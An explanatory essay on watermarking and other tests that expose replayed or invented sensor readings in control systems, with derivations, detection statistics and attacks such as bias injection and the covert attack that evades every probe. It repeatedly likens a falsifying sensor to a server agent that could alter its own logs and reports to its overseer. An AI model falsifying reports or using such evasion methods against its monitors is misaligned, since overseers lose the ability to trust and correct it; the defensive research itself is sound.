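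For the water tank that a controller holds at 60 degrees, the matrix is a single number. If A + BL is 0.9 and I − KC is 0.5, that number is their product, 0.45. If the filter's prediction is 2 degrees away from the recorded prediction when the replay starts, the gap falls to 0.9 degrees after one step and to less than 0.04 after five, even if the attacker is boiling the tank.

The product is stable in any plant with one variable and one sensor, not just with these numbers, because a working controller keeps the first factor between −1 and 1 and a Kalman filter keeps the second between 0 and 1. With several variables, the product can be unstable even when the controller and the filter both work properly, but an operator can't count on that to expose a replay. Good design makes the effects of past errors fade, and this also lets replayed readings pass as normal.

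### What agreement between readings can prove

Satchidanandan and Kumar class such defences as passive, in contrast to active ones that disturb the plant in ways the attacker doesn't know. A passive check tests whether the reported readings are consistent, so an attacker who controls all of them can pass it. The attacker can either calculate false readings that are consistent, as in false data injection, or replay readings recorded when they were true.

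A grid attacker has to steal the measurement matrix H and break into substations, whereas the server agent already has the knowledge and access it would need to falsify readings. If the agent's backup log, disk readings and nightly report agree the next morning, that counts in its favour only to the extent that it could not have altered at least one of them.

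## How does a secret random probe expose a replayed or invented reading?

A replay goes unnoticed because the controller soon issues the same commands as on the day of the recording. The operator can detect it by adding a small, secret random change to every command and checking that the readings respond to these changes. Replayed readings show the plant responding to the changes made on the day of the recording instead of the current ones, and invented readings don't respond to any. Engineers call this watermarking, after the hidden marks that identify the owner of a film or a document.

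Mo and Sinopoli proposed the method in 2009 to detect replay, and their version is now called physical watermarking. In 2016 Satchidanandan and Kumar extended it to sensors that may report anything, and called this dynamic watermarking.

### Random noise in the commands

In Mo and Sinopoli's scheme, the controller computes its usual command and then adds a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero, so the additions don't push the plant steadily in one direction. The Kalman filter now accounts for the additions in its predictions but is otherwise unchanged, and the chi-squared test stays the same.

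In the water tank, a replay succeeded because the gap between the filter's current prediction and the recorded one shrank to 45% of its size at every step. With the random additions, every step also opens a new gap, because the filter accounts for the change the controller has just made, while the recorded reading reflects a different one. Old gaps still shrink, but the total never settles at zero.

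The size of the effect follows from a theorem of Mo and Sinopoli's, which Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, restate in a survey of the field. For a plant with m sensors, the test scales the squared residual so that it averages m in normal operation. Under a replay, the average approaches

m + 2 tr(CᵀP⁻¹CU), where U = BQBᵀ + MUMᵀ

Q is the covariance of the random additions, meaning their size in each direction, and P is the covariance of honest residuals. M is the matrix (A + BL)(I − KC), which determines how fast gaps fade, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. U measures how far one set of random additions moves the predictions, including the fading effects of earlier additions. The formula doubles U because today's additions and the unrelated ones in the recording both contribute.

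Suppose each addition changes the tank's temperature by an amount whose variance is a quarter of an honest residual's. M is 0.45, so U is 0.25/(1 − 0.45²), or about 0.31, and the average squared residual rises from 1 to about 1.63. Given enough readings, the chi-squared test can now detect the replay.

### A sensor that simulates the plant

A replay is a crude attack. A malicious sensor with a good model of the plant could generate false readings to suit the occasion, and the 2009 theorem doesn't cover that. Satchidanandan and Kumar analyse it, starting with a plant that has one variable:

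x[t+1] = a x[t] + b(g(z) + e[t]) + w[t+1]

Here x is the true state and z is what the sensor reports. The control rule g turns the reports so far into a command, and e is the probe, the secret random change that the actuator adds to that command. The plant's own random disturbance is w, and a and b are known numbers. Both e and w are normally distributed with mean zero and variances σₑ² and σ_w². The sensor may have access to everything in the equation, including the probe's variance, except the values of e.

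Without the probe, the sensor can compute every command in advance from its own reports and the rule that sets the commands. It can then simulate the plant, using its own random numbers in place of w, and report the simulated readings without measuring the real plant. These reports have exactly the same statistics as honest ones, so no test on them can detect the substitution.

A simulation lacks the plant's response to the probe e. A sensor that measures the plant can subtract a x[t] and b g(z) from the new state, leaving b e[t] + w[t+1]. This sum, called the surprise, is the part of the plant's movement that the sensor couldn't have predicted. The sensor can't tell how much of the surprise came from the probe and how much from the disturbance.

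### The two variance tests

The actuator knows e, so it can calculate two averages from the reports over a long run:

- Test 1: the average of (z[t+1] − a z[t] − b g(z) − b e[t])² must equal σ_w².
- Test 2: the average of (z[t+1] − a z[t] − b g(z))² must equal σ_w² + b²σₑ².

An honest sensor reports z = x. The bracket in Test 1 is then w, and the bracket in Test 2 is the surprise, b e + w, so both averages match their expected values.

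Suppose the sensor is dishonest, b is 1, the disturbance variance is 1, the probe variance is 0.25, and the control rule uses only the latest reading.

| What the sensor reports | Test 1 (should be 1) | Test 2 (should be 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1 | 1.25 |
| A simulation with disturbances of variance 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| A simulation with disturbances of variance 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| A recording from a day with the probe on | 1.5 | 1.25 |
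| The real surprises, multiplied by −0.6 | 1 | 0.45 |

A simulation or recording can pass Test 2 if it is noisy enough, but then it fails Test 1 because subtracting the probe adds variance to readings that never responded to it, whereas it removes variance from genuine readings.

The last row shows why Test 1 isn't enough. A sensor that flips the sign of each surprise and shrinks it to 60% leaves −1.6e − 0.6w after the subtraction. The variance of that remainder is 2.56 × 0.25 + 0.36 = 1, so the sensor passes Test 1 and only Test 2 catches it.

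### Why a dishonest sensor can't pass both

Let v be the distortion, the difference between the surprise that the reports imply and the real one. Satchidanandan and Kumar call the long-run average of v² the additive distortion power. They prove that if the reports pass both tests, this power is zero.

1. After subtracting the probe, the actuator is left with v + w. Test 1 requires its average square to match that of w alone, so the average of v² plus twice the average of vw must be zero. A sensor that lies therefore has to make v cancel part of the real disturbance.
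2. Test 2, combined with Test 1, requires the average of ev to be zero. The distortion has to be uncorrelated with the probe.
3. The sensor sees only the sum b e + w. Its best estimate of w is a fixed fraction of that sum, σ_w²/(σ_w² + b²σₑ²), which is 0.8 in the example. Any distortion that tracks w must therefore also track the probe, in a fixed proportion. Since step 2 forbids tracking the probe, the distortion can't track w either.
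4. The average of vw is then zero, and by step 1 so is the average of v².

The secret matters in step 3. If σₑ² is zero, the fraction becomes 1, and the sensor can compute w exactly and replace it with a disturbance of its own.

The result carries over to plants with several sensors, even if all of them are malicious and work together, so the actuators don't need a single trustworthy measurement. Watermarking only reveals that something is wrong, though, and doesn't reconstruct the true state as Fawzi and colleagues' recovery method does. Satchidanandan and Kumar propose disconnecting the sensors once a problem is detected and relying on the plant to be stable without them.

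For a plant with |a| < 1, where disturbances die out without any control, they also prove that the average squared difference between the reported and true states is zero. If the sensors pass the tests, the operator can then trust that the plant performs, on average, as well as the readings suggest.

### What the theorem assumes

- The actuators are honest and keep the probe secret, which already excludes Stuxnet and the server agent.
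- Reports travel over a secure network, so nobody else can alter them on the way, and all actuators receive the same ones.
- The operator knows the plant's equation and the variance of its disturbances.
- The plant is linear, and its parameters don't change.
- In a plant with several variables, the sensors together measure the whole state and the actuators can push every variable independently. Mathematically, the rank of B must equal the number of variables.
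- The disturbances follow a normal distribution, or else the probe follows the same distribution as they do.
- The tests run for ever.

An inaccurate model of the system can make the tests useless even without an attacker. In *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems*, Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues (2017) simulated a self-driving car in gusty wind. The test didn't distinguish an attack from normal driving when its model of the car left out the wind, but it did once they added a model of the wind.

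Later papers relax some of the other conditions. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) lets the system estimate its own parameters from its inputs and outputs while it runs, and proves that the estimates converge to the true values. Presumably the readings have to be genuine while the system is making these estimates. *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues, 2019) handles plants whose parameters change over time in a known way, such as a car that turns and changes speed. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends physical watermarking to nonlinear plants.

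### Delayed responses and hidden states

Many plants have states that no sensor measures, and a command may take several steps to affect a reading. For example, a push changes a cart's speed at once, but a position sensor registers the effect only one step later. Hespanhol and colleagues point out that on such a plant, a test that compares each residual with the probe from one step earlier misses the attack even if the attacker has replaced the entire signal with a simulation, because an honest reading wouldn't have responded to that probe yet either.

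The solution is to calculate how long a probe takes to reach the sensors. If k is the smallest number for which C(A + BL)ᵏB isn't zero, the test compares each residual with the probe from k + 1 steps earlier. For the cart, k is 1, so the test uses the probe from two steps earlier. The residuals must have their normal covariance and be uncorrelated with the delayed probe. With these changes, the method works for almost any linear plant that a controller can stabilise, including plants with hidden states and fewer actuators than variables.

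Hespanhol and colleagues' guarantee covers more complicated plants than Satchidanandan and Kumar's theorem, but fewer attacks. It assumes that the attacker reports a fixed mixture of the real readings and readings from a simulated plant. Replay is essentially the special case in which the real readings have no weight. Satchidanandan and Kumar's theorem allows any strategy, including one that changes from moment to moment. An operator with a complicated plant therefore has weaker assurance against an attacker who doesn't use a fixed mixture.

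### A day of replayed readings

Nobody can run a test forever, so the operator must compare a finite average with a threshold. For the plant in the table, with one reading every five minutes, the operator could apply Test 1 to each day's 288 readings. Honest readings should average 1 and replayed ones 1.5, so a threshold of 1.25 is a natural choice.

The sum of 288 squared honest residuals follows a chi-squared distribution with 288 degrees of freedom. It exceeds 288 × 1.25 on about 0.25% of days, causing about one false alarm every 400 days. A replay that lasts all day stays below the threshold about 1.8% of the time. If it continues for a second day, it stays below the threshold on both days about 0.03% of the time.

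Without the probe, the test flags a replay on 0.25% of days, as often as it flags honest readings.

The operator can also check directly whether the same readings follow the probe. To do this, the operator multiplies each day's residuals, calculated from the reports, by the corresponding probe values and averages the products. The average should be about 0.25, the probe's variance, for honest readings and about zero for a replay. With a threshold of 0.12, both false alarms and misses fall below 0.02%. The variance test does worse because it ignores which residual belongs to which probe value.

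Simulations in *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) support this, with a correlation detector outperforming the chi-squared detector in every case. They also show that running both can help distinguish a fault from an attack. When a sensor developed a fault, only the chi-squared detector raised an alarm, because the faulty readings still followed the probe. An alarm from the chi-squared detector alone therefore suggests a fault but doesn't prove one, because a malicious sensor could also add noise to genuine readings and leave the correlation intact.

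### How long does detection take?

Daily windows can delay detection. If a replay starts at noon, half of that day's readings are honest, the average is about 1.25, and the chance of detection is about 50%. The operator may not find out until the following midnight.

Sequential tests update their result after every reading. The most common is CUSUM (cumulative sum). It calculates how many times more likely each reading would be during an attack than in normal operation, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. It resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. The total keeps falling back in normal operation but climbs during an attack until it crosses a threshold.

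Such a test has two main performance measures, the average delay between the start of an attack and the alarm, and the average time between false alarms. Raising the threshold lengthens both. *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Physical Watermarking* (2021) explains that no test gives the shortest delay for every possible starting time, but that CUSUM comes close to the shortest worst-case delay when false alarms are rare.

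The speed of the climb is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the readings look with and without an attack. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential detection of Replay attacks*, apply CUSUM to replay and show that the delay is inversely proportional to this divergence when false alarms are rare. Liu and colleagues, in their 2019 paper, derive a formula for the divergence under replay, which for the plant in the example reduces to

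D = p − ½ ln(1 + p)

where p is the variance of the probe's effect divided by that of the disturbance. The average delay is then roughly ln(N)/D readings, where N is the average number of readings between false alarms. With p = 0.25, D is 0.138. If the operator accepts one false alarm in 400 days, as with the daily test, N is 115,200 and the delay comes to about 84 readings, or seven hours.

This figure holds only if CUSUM uses each residual together with the probe value behind it, as *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* (2018) proposed. A version that uses only the residuals has a divergence of about 0.047 and takes nearly three times as long, around 20 hours.

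CUSUM requires a model of the attack to calculate the ratio, which is reasonable for replay. Satchidanandan and Kumar object that an arbitrary attacker's readings have no known distribution, and that a malicious sensor could behave well for years first, so no test can ever clear a sensor for good. Their method keeps testing the most recent readings, with a threshold based only on what honest readings would look like. In their simulation, a sensor turned malicious at step 4,500, subtracting its best estimate of each disturbance and adding a random number of its own. The test score began to rise at about that step. An operator could use CUSUM to detect replay quickly and a moving-window test for everything else, but running both would produce more false alarms.

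### How large should the probe be?

A larger probe speeds up detection but disturbs the plant more. In the one-variable plant, the variance of the state is proportional to σ_w² + b²σₑ², so the added variance is easy to calculate. The delays below assume a CUSUM test, five-minute readings and one false alarm in 400 days.

| Probe variance (disturbance = 1) | Increase in the plant's typical deviation | Average delay in detecting a replay |
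|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 8 days |
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 38 hours |
| 0.25 | 12% | 7 hours |
| 1 | 41% | 90 minutes |

For small probes, D is close to p/2, so halving the probe's variance roughly doubles the delay. The tolerable delay depends on the plant. Eight days may be acceptable for detecting an attack meant to wear out rotors over months, but not for one that can burst a tank in an hour. The table leaves out the wear that the probe's extra movements cause on valves and motors.

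In Mo and Sinopoli's scheme, too, the loss of control quality and the rise in the squared residuals are both proportional to the probe's variance, so there is no mathematically best size and the operator has to decide how much loss is acceptable. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014) treat detection as something gained by giving up control performance in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, and *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) still frames the problem as maximising the chance of detection for a fixed loss.

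Against replay, the mathematically optimal probe usually puts all its noise into the single combination of actuators that moves the readings most for a given loss. But Hespanhol and colleagues' theorem requires a probe that varies in every direction, and Satchidanandan and Kumar give each actuator independent noise. The probe that detects replay with the least loss can therefore leave the plant open to an attacker who invents readings.

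The designer can also correlate the probe from one step to the next, which gives more freedom to choose signals that the plant responds to strongly. But such a probe is less fresh, according to Liu and colleagues' survey, because an attacker who works out part of the current value learns something about the next one.

When the disturbances don't follow a normal distribution, Satchidanandan and Kumar's proof requires the probe's effect to have the same distribution as the disturbance. The two then have the same variance, so the operator can't choose the probe's size, and the bottom row of the table applies.

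Another way to reduce the burden of probing is to probe only some of the time. *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Naha, Teixeira and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that keeps a running estimate of the probability that an attack has begun. The controller adds the probe when the estimate passes a low threshold, and an alarm sounds when the estimate passes a high one. The researchers found in simulations that the best policy has this two-threshold form, but they have no formal proof.

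This scheme eventually starts probing even during a perfect replay, which looks normal without the probe. The estimated probability of an attack includes the chance that one starts at any given step, so it rises slowly to the low threshold for probing even when the readings carry no information. The attacker still gains the time until then, which may be long if the operator believes attacks are rare.

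Some schemes avoid the loss of control quality by marking the sensor's output and removing the mark at the receiver before the controller uses the reading. Naha and colleagues warn that this can fail if the attacker takes over the sensor and inserts false data before the marking step. The false data then carries a valid mark, much as a signing program will sign an old disk reading along with a fresh nonce.

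### Brief lies

If a sensor sends a thousand false readings and then reports what it measures forever after, its average distortion power over unlimited time is zero, however large the distortions were. Porter and colleagues therefore state that attacks of finite duration are "not guaranteed to be detected".

Finite windows reduce the problem, as Satchidanandan and Kumar intended, but a large distortion can still go undetected. In the daily test, the squared residuals of genuine readings add up to about 288, and the alarm goes off at 360. A single distortion of 8.5 times the typical disturbance adds about 72, which brings the expected total to the threshold, so the test misses it about half the time. A distortion of five times the typical disturbance raises the chance of an alarm that day only from 0.25% to about 4%.

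An operator can add a check on single readings, because normal noise almost never produces a residual that large. The attacker's answer is to spread the lie out, and whether that works depends on the plant. If d is the gap between the reported and the true state, Satchidanandan and Kumar show that

d[t+1] = a d[t] + v[t+1]

When a is 0.9, a gap of 5 shrinks to 1.7 within ten steps unless the sensor keeps distorting its reports, but when a is 1 the gap never shrinks. A vehicle's position has an a of 1 because the vehicle stays where it is until something moves it. A malicious position sensor could add 0.1 to its reports at each of 50 steps and then report every later movement accurately. Its reports would stay wrong by 5 permanently, and the controller would steer the vehicle to the wrong place. Neither check is likely to detect this, because the 50 distortions together add only about 0.5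 to the sum of squares, out of the 72 available, and each is a tenth of the typical disturbance. The theorem about true and reported states doesn't rule this out because it applies only when |a| is less than 1.

Even in a stable plant, where the gap fades, a short lie can do lasting damage if someone makes an irreversible decision in the meantime, such as venting a tank or shutting down a line. Similarly, a single false report from the server agent on the night the backup failed could lead the engineer to delete the only other copy of the data.

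## How well do the probes work on real equipment, and what do they cost?

Secret probes have exposed false readings on real solar inverters, a small motor and an industrial control testbed, all in laboratories. The results for whole power grids come from simulations. Most of the hardware studies don't report how often the tests raise false alarms or how much the probes disturb the equipment.

Simulations leave open whether the probes work on real equipment, because the tests depend on noise, and real noise may not behave like a random number generator. In *Secure Monitoring and Control of Solar Power Distribution System Through Dynamic Watermarking*, a presentation on a project led from Texas A&M University, Xie (2023) argues that only experiments can show whether a tiny probe survives passing through a real machine. Many studies compromise with hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which researchers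 connect real control electronics to a computer that simulates the rest of the equipment in real time.

### Power grids and solar inverters

A grid has to generate as much power as its customers use. Automatic generation control keeps the two in balance by adjusting generators' output in response to measurements of frequency and of power flows between areas. A false frequency reading can make generators cut their output when they should raise it.

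In *An Online Detection Framework for Cyber Attacks on Automatic Generation Control*, Huang, Satchidanandan and colleagues (2018) simulated a watermark in the generators' commands on a four-area grid and a 140-bus grid. The generators need no new hardware. Kumar's Power Magazine article, *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a simulated four-area grid in which a destabilising attack began at minute 10 and the watermark test raised an alarm at minute 11. An operator would normally have noticed at minute 18. Kumar says the probe is too small to disrupt normal operation, but gives no figures for the disturbance or for false alarms. *Detection of Cyber Attacks in Renewable-rich Microgrids Using Dynamic Watermarking* (2020) also reports timely detection, in a simulated network of three solar units disconnected from the main grid.

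The hardware tests are on inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current of the grid. Ibrahim, Kim and colleagues, in *A Robust Method to Secure a Multi-Inverter Grid Tied PV and Battery*, describe a laboratory set-up with two 3-kilowatt inverters and a power source that stands in for the grid. The probe goes into each inverter's control signal, and a detector runs two tests on the current that each inverter's sensor reports. In one attack the researchers added false harmonics (ripples at multiples of the grid's frequency) to one inverter's readings. In the other they shrank the reported current of the second inverter. Xie gives the test variances for both attacks:

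| Attack | Inverter 1, before and after | Inverter 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| False harmonics on inverter 1 | 298, then 619 | 259, then 259 |
| Reduced current on inverter 2 | 294, then 294 | 259, then 708 |

The variance at least doubled on the attacked inverter and did not change on the other, so the detector also located the attack. Neither source gives a detection time or a false alarm rate. Neither reports the same attacks with the probe switched off, so it is hard to tell how much the probe contributed. Harmonics and a sudden drop in current are fairly crude changes, and a passive check might have caught them too. *Cyber-Secure and Safe Operation of Solar Photovoltaic Power Distribution Systems* (2024) describes further tests on a 3-kilowatt inverter, in which the detector estimated the inverter's equations during operation instead of relying on the manufacturer's.

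Bjorndal, Balahewa and colleagues (2026), in *Irradiance-Driven Natural Watermarking for Detection of False Data Injection in PV Inverters*, credit an earlier dynamic watermarking scheme with consistently detecting attacks, including stealthy ones, within 8 milliseconds, but object that the noise it injects inevitably distorts the inverter's output. Their alternative injects nothing and relies on passing clouds, which change the voltage inside the inverter in ways an outsider can hardly predict. The detector checks that the reported output responds to those changes.

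In their tests, the detector identified replay attacks and added noise within 15 milliseconds, less than one cycle of the American grid. An attacker who simulated the inverter went undetected until the internal voltage varied by 5 to 10%. The main tests used hardware-in-the-loop, and a second set used a physical inverter of a different type. *Cyber attack detection in renewable-rich IBR-dominated microgrids*, by Balahewa, Bjorndal and colleagues, applies the same idea to small local grids, also with hardware-in-the-loop.

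This removes the burden of probing, but the operator no longer decides when to probe. A good simulation could go undetected for a long time under a steady sky. The method also assumes that the sensor measuring the internal voltage can be trusted, whereas Satchidanandan and Kumar's theorem doesn't require any sensor to be trustworthy.

### Process control and vehicles

*Security of Cyber-Physical Systems. From Theory to Testbeds and Validation* (2017) is one of the few hardware studies to show false alarms. It describes replayed readings and two kinds of invented readings on a testbed for SCADA, the software companies use to monitor and control industrial equipment. Some short peaks in the detection score crossed the alarm threshold before any attack started, and the researchers count these as false positives or system faults. Changing the watermark's statistics over time improved detection,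 but when the attacker had learned how the equipment responds to commands, the score still stayed below the threshold most of the time.

Kumar lists other tests of dynamic watermarking: a laboratory model of an automated transport system, a two-tank process, a two-rotor model helicopter, and a self-driving Lincoln MKZ on a proving ground. *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) also mentions a laboratory demonstration followed by one on a real vehicle in autonomous mode. The car is probably the closest the method has come to ordinary use, but neither source gives detection times or error rates, so they show only that the method can run on a car.

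### DynaMark and the choice of probe strength

A fixed probe wastes effort when nothing is wrong and may be too weak when something is. Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2026), in *DynaMark*, adjust its strength continuously in machine tool controllers, which steer equipment such as drills and milling machines. (They reserve the term "dynamic watermarking" for this kind of adjustment, which isn't how Satchidanandan and Kumar use it.)

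DynaMark sets the strength of its probes with reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to earn a high score. At each step, the program receives the latest position reading and the detector's estimate of the probability of an attack, then chooses the variance of the next probe. It loses points for large probes and for pushing the machine off the path it would otherwise have followed. It gains points when the estimated probability is far from 50%, even if the detector is confidently wrong, so the evidence that DynaMark works has to come from its test results.

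The most detailed tests ran on an emulator of a Siemens controller, so they are simulations. In 40 runs with a replay attack, the first alarm always came after one reading. Aftabi and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the score removed:

| What earns or loses points | Average delay, in readings | Disturbance to the machine's path (full score = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe size, path and confidence | 1.0 | 1 |
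| Confidence only | 0 | 99 |
| Probe size and path | 9.3 | 0.06 |
| Probe size only | 34 | 0.06 |

Cutting the last reading from the detection delay multiplies the disturbance by about 100. A simpler rule, which strengthened the probe in proportion to the estimated probability of an attack, was slower or less reliable than DynaMark. The simpler rule starts with a very weak probe, which produces little evidence during a replay, so the estimate and the probe's strength rise too slowly.

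The test on real hardware used a stepper motor whose control software resembles that of 3D printers. The researchers trained the program on an emulator of the motor and then transferred it to the real one. They replayed old position readings to the detector while reversing the commands to the motor, and the estimated probability of an attack reached 1 within five readings. They had set the alarm threshold so that about one genuine reading in 200 would cross it. A machine that takes 1,000 readings a second would therefore raise about five false alarms a second, so an operator would have to act on the accumulated probability and ignore single alarms.

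In normal operation on the motor, the probe's variance peaked at about 0.009 square millivolts. The researchers also used a single linear model to calculate fixed probes for the same motor. Those had variances from 0.04 to 0.87, depending on how much loss of control quality the researchers allowed. They used only the emulator to compare how well the methods detected spoofing and how much disturbance they caused.

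Aftabi and colleagues prove that the probe's effect on the machine's path stays bounded near normal operation. Their detection analysis covers replay attacks, but they don't offer a counterpart to the theorem about sensors that may report anything. A factory would also need to build a simulator from its own data and tune the method for each process.

### Cameras and learned predictions

All of these detectors need a formula for what an honest sensor should report after a given command, and nobody can write one down for a camera. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026), where each image consists of 76,800 numbers, uses a neural network that learns the prediction from examples. The same approach might suit other observations that lack known equations, which include most of what an AI agent's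 overseer sees.

The study is entirely a simulation. A robot arm reaches for a target while avoiding a moving human arm, guided by a camera that sends 30 images a second. The detector works as follows:

1. An encoder, itself a trained network, compresses each image into 64 numbers.
2. The controller adds a secret random change to its command, with a strength that a program like DynaMark chooses.
3. A second network predicts the next four sets of 64 numbers from the current set and the commands actually sent, including the secret changes.
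4. The detector compares the predictions with the encoded images that arrive. Persistent errors raise its estimate of the probability of a replay.

In 29 of 30 replay attacks tested with the probe, the estimate crossed the alarm threshold only after the attack began, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the other, it crossed the threshold both before and after the attack began. Without the probe, the detector caught none of the 30. This comparison, which the published inverter results lack, is good evidence that the probe made the detections possible.

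The detector also raised false alarms in 6 of 30 runs without an attack. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 39%. A separate test connected the detector to an emergency stop. The robot came within 3 centimetres of the human arm in 20 of 30 attacks without the stop and in none of 30 with it, though two of the 30 stops came before the attack had started.

Parameshwaran and colleagues state that their results don't establish a formal safety guarantee. They have only an approximate formula for the prediction errors under replay, whereas Satchidanandan and Kumar's theorem covers any strategy. The formula assumes that the recording comes from a closely similar situation and that honest errors follow a normal distribution.

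A learned predictor also has weaknesses that a formula doesn't. The encoder discards most of each image, so an attacker might be able to alter something that matters to a person without changing the 64 numbers much. If the scene changes in a way the training examples didn't cover, the prediction errors may look like an attack, as gusts of wind did in Hespanhol and colleagues' simulated car.

### PyCRA and the race against the spoofer

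Designers can build the probe into sensors that, like radar, send out a signal and measure what comes back. In *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016) extend PyCRA, a method they first published in 2015. The sensor switches its signal off for a few milliseconds at random moments. The real echo then dies away, so any signal that remains must come from a spoofer.

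The PyCRA paper tested its method on the type of sensor that measures wheel speed for a car's anti-lock brakes. The sensor creates a magnetic field, and the teeth of a rotating metal ring disturb the field as they pass. The test rig used a ring from a Mazda RX7, a motor to turn it and a second coil to inject a false speed. The attacker knew about PyCRA and switched off its own coil as soon as it detected that the sensor had turned off its magnetic field.

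In more than 30 experiments, detection depended on how long the attacker's signal took to stop. When the sensor took 10,000 samples a second, it reliably caught attackers whose signals took 500 to 700 microseconds to stop. At 30,000 samples a second, it caught those whose signals took 100 to 200 microseconds. Shoukry and colleagues argued that this was fast enough, because the signal from any coil powerful enough for the attack would take much longer than 200 microseconds to stop.

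PyCRA's check relies on the attacker's hardware being slow to switch off. *Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) built the check into a medical drop counter and bypassed it completely with a cheap microcontroller and a few crude electrical parts. Drop counters typically use a beam of light, and a light source can switch off far faster than a large coil. A digital sensor also records nothing between samples. At 10,000 samples a second the gaps last 100 microseconds, and a spoofer that detects the sensor's beam going off and stops within one gap leaves no signal to measure.

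Shoukry and colleagues also proposed adding a period of very weak signal to each challenge, which slows the attacker because a weak signal takes longer to distinguish from noise. Halving the signal's strength quadruples the time needed. But Shin and colleagues concluded that no robust, general defence against spoofing of such sensors existed at the time.

PyCRA transmits its challenge in the open, so the challenge is secret only until the sensor switches off. After that, security depends entirely on how fast the spoofer reacts. In Satchidanandan and Kumar's scheme, the plant's own disturbances hide the probe, so reacting faster doesn't help a malicious sensor unless it can learn the probe some other way before its report is due.

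### Use by utilities and plants

It is unclear whether any utility or factory uses these probes routinely. The solar project received a $4.4 million grant from the US Department of Energy, according to Texas A&M Engineering's *Researchers receive $4.4M Department of Energy grant to enhance solar technology* (2019). In April 2023, the team was testing the method on a commercial inverter in the laboratory, and Xie still listed a demonstration at a utility's solar farm in Evansville, Indiana, as future work.

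According to Ibrahim and colleagues, most solar and battery installations use commercial inverters whose control hardware is closed to outsiders, so the owner can't add a probe to the commands. They propose a separate device that adds the probe to the direct current flowing into the inverter. This would work with any manufacturer's inverter, but their reported results come from hardware-in-the-loop tests. Aftabi and colleagues say that machine tool controllers are mostly closed as well.

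The loss of performance probably discourages owners too. A probe disturbs the equipment every day to guard against an attack that may never come, and owners have little published evidence on false alarms to help them decide whether it is worthwhile. Automatic generation control avoids the problem of closed hardware because the grid operator already sends the commands, but the evidence for using probes there still comes from simulations.

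## Which attackers defeat the probes in control systems?

Satchidanandan and Kumar's theorem holds for any strategy a malicious sensor might use, provided the sensor cannot learn the probe or send its own commands. An attacker who can add commands and rewrite every reading passes both watermark tests, however large the probe is. Other attackers succeed by reading the commands, or by disturbing the plant in a way that never shows in the readings.

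### What an attacker knows, reads and changes

Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, describe attackers by three things: how well they know the plant beforehand, which signals they can read, and which they can change. Someone who only eavesdrops does no damage but can collect what a later attack needs. Applied to the main attacks, the scheme looks like this:

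| Attack | Knows about the plant | Reads | Changes | Does a probe in the commands expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Nothing | Readings, in advance | Readings | Yes |
| Simulated readings from a malicious sensor | Its equations | Readings | Readings | Yes |
| Simulated readings that follow the commands | Its equations | Commands | Readings | No |
| Bias injection | Its long-run response to a constant push | Nothing | Some commands or readings | No |
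| Zero-dynamics attack | Its exact equations | Nothing | Commands | No |
| Covert attack | Its equations | Nothing, in the simplest form | Commands and readings | No |

In a bias injection attack, the attacker slowly introduces a constant error, keeping the residual below the alarm threshold. The plant still responds to the probe as usual, so only the threshold limits the attack. In a laboratory experiment with four water tanks, Teixeira and colleagues used bias injection to make a tank overflow in about two and a half minutes without setting off the alarm.

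### The covert attack

Smith (2011), in *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems*, described the most powerful attack in the table five years before Satchidanandan and Kumar published their tests. It is easiest to follow in their one-variable plant, where x is the true state, z the reported state, g(z) the controller's command, e the probe and w the natural disturbance. The attacker adds its own input, u_a, to the command:

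x[t+1] = a x[t] + b(g(z) + e[t] + u_a[t]) + w[t+1]

Since the attacker knows a, b and its own input, it can calculate how far that input has moved the plant. This drift, d, starts at zero and follows

d[t+1] = a d[t] + b u_a[t]

The attacker subtracts the drift from every reading, so the controller receives z = x − d. Substituting the two equations gives the next report:

z[t+1] = x[t+1] − d[t+1]

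= a x[t] + b(g(z) + e[t] + u_a[t]) + w[t+1] − a d[t] − b u_a[t]

= a(x[t] − d[t]) + b(g(z) + e[t]) + w[t+1]

= a z[t] + b(g(z) + e[t]) + w[t+1]

The last line is the equation of an unattacked plant. It contains the probe because the real plant responded to it, and the attacker removed only its own contribution. Test 1 therefore leaves w and Test 2 leaves b e + w, as they would without an attack.

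The attacker never learns the probe and doesn't need to. It doesn't need to read x either if it can add −d to the signal on its way to the controller. A larger probe or a better statistical test wouldn't help the operator, because the reports are exactly what an untouched plant would have sent given the same probe and disturbances.

Suppose a is 0.9, b is 1 and the attacker adds 1 to every command. The plant drifts by 1 unit after one step, 6.5 after ten and 8.8 after twenty, and eventually settles 10 units away from where it should be. The controller would normally counteract this drift, but it acts on the reported state, which shows no drift. If the attacker had added the same input but left the readings alone, the average in Test 1 would have doubled from 1 to 2, and the daily test would have caught the attack.

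In a plant where a is 1, such as a vehicle's position, the drift keeps growing by 1 at every step. The attacker also can't stop falsifying readings as soon as it stops adding its input. If a is 0.9 and the drift is 10 when the input stops, the attacker has to falsify readings for another 44 steps before the drift falls below 0.1. If a is 1, the drift doesn't shrink on its own, so the attacker has to push the plant back first or falsify the readings forever.

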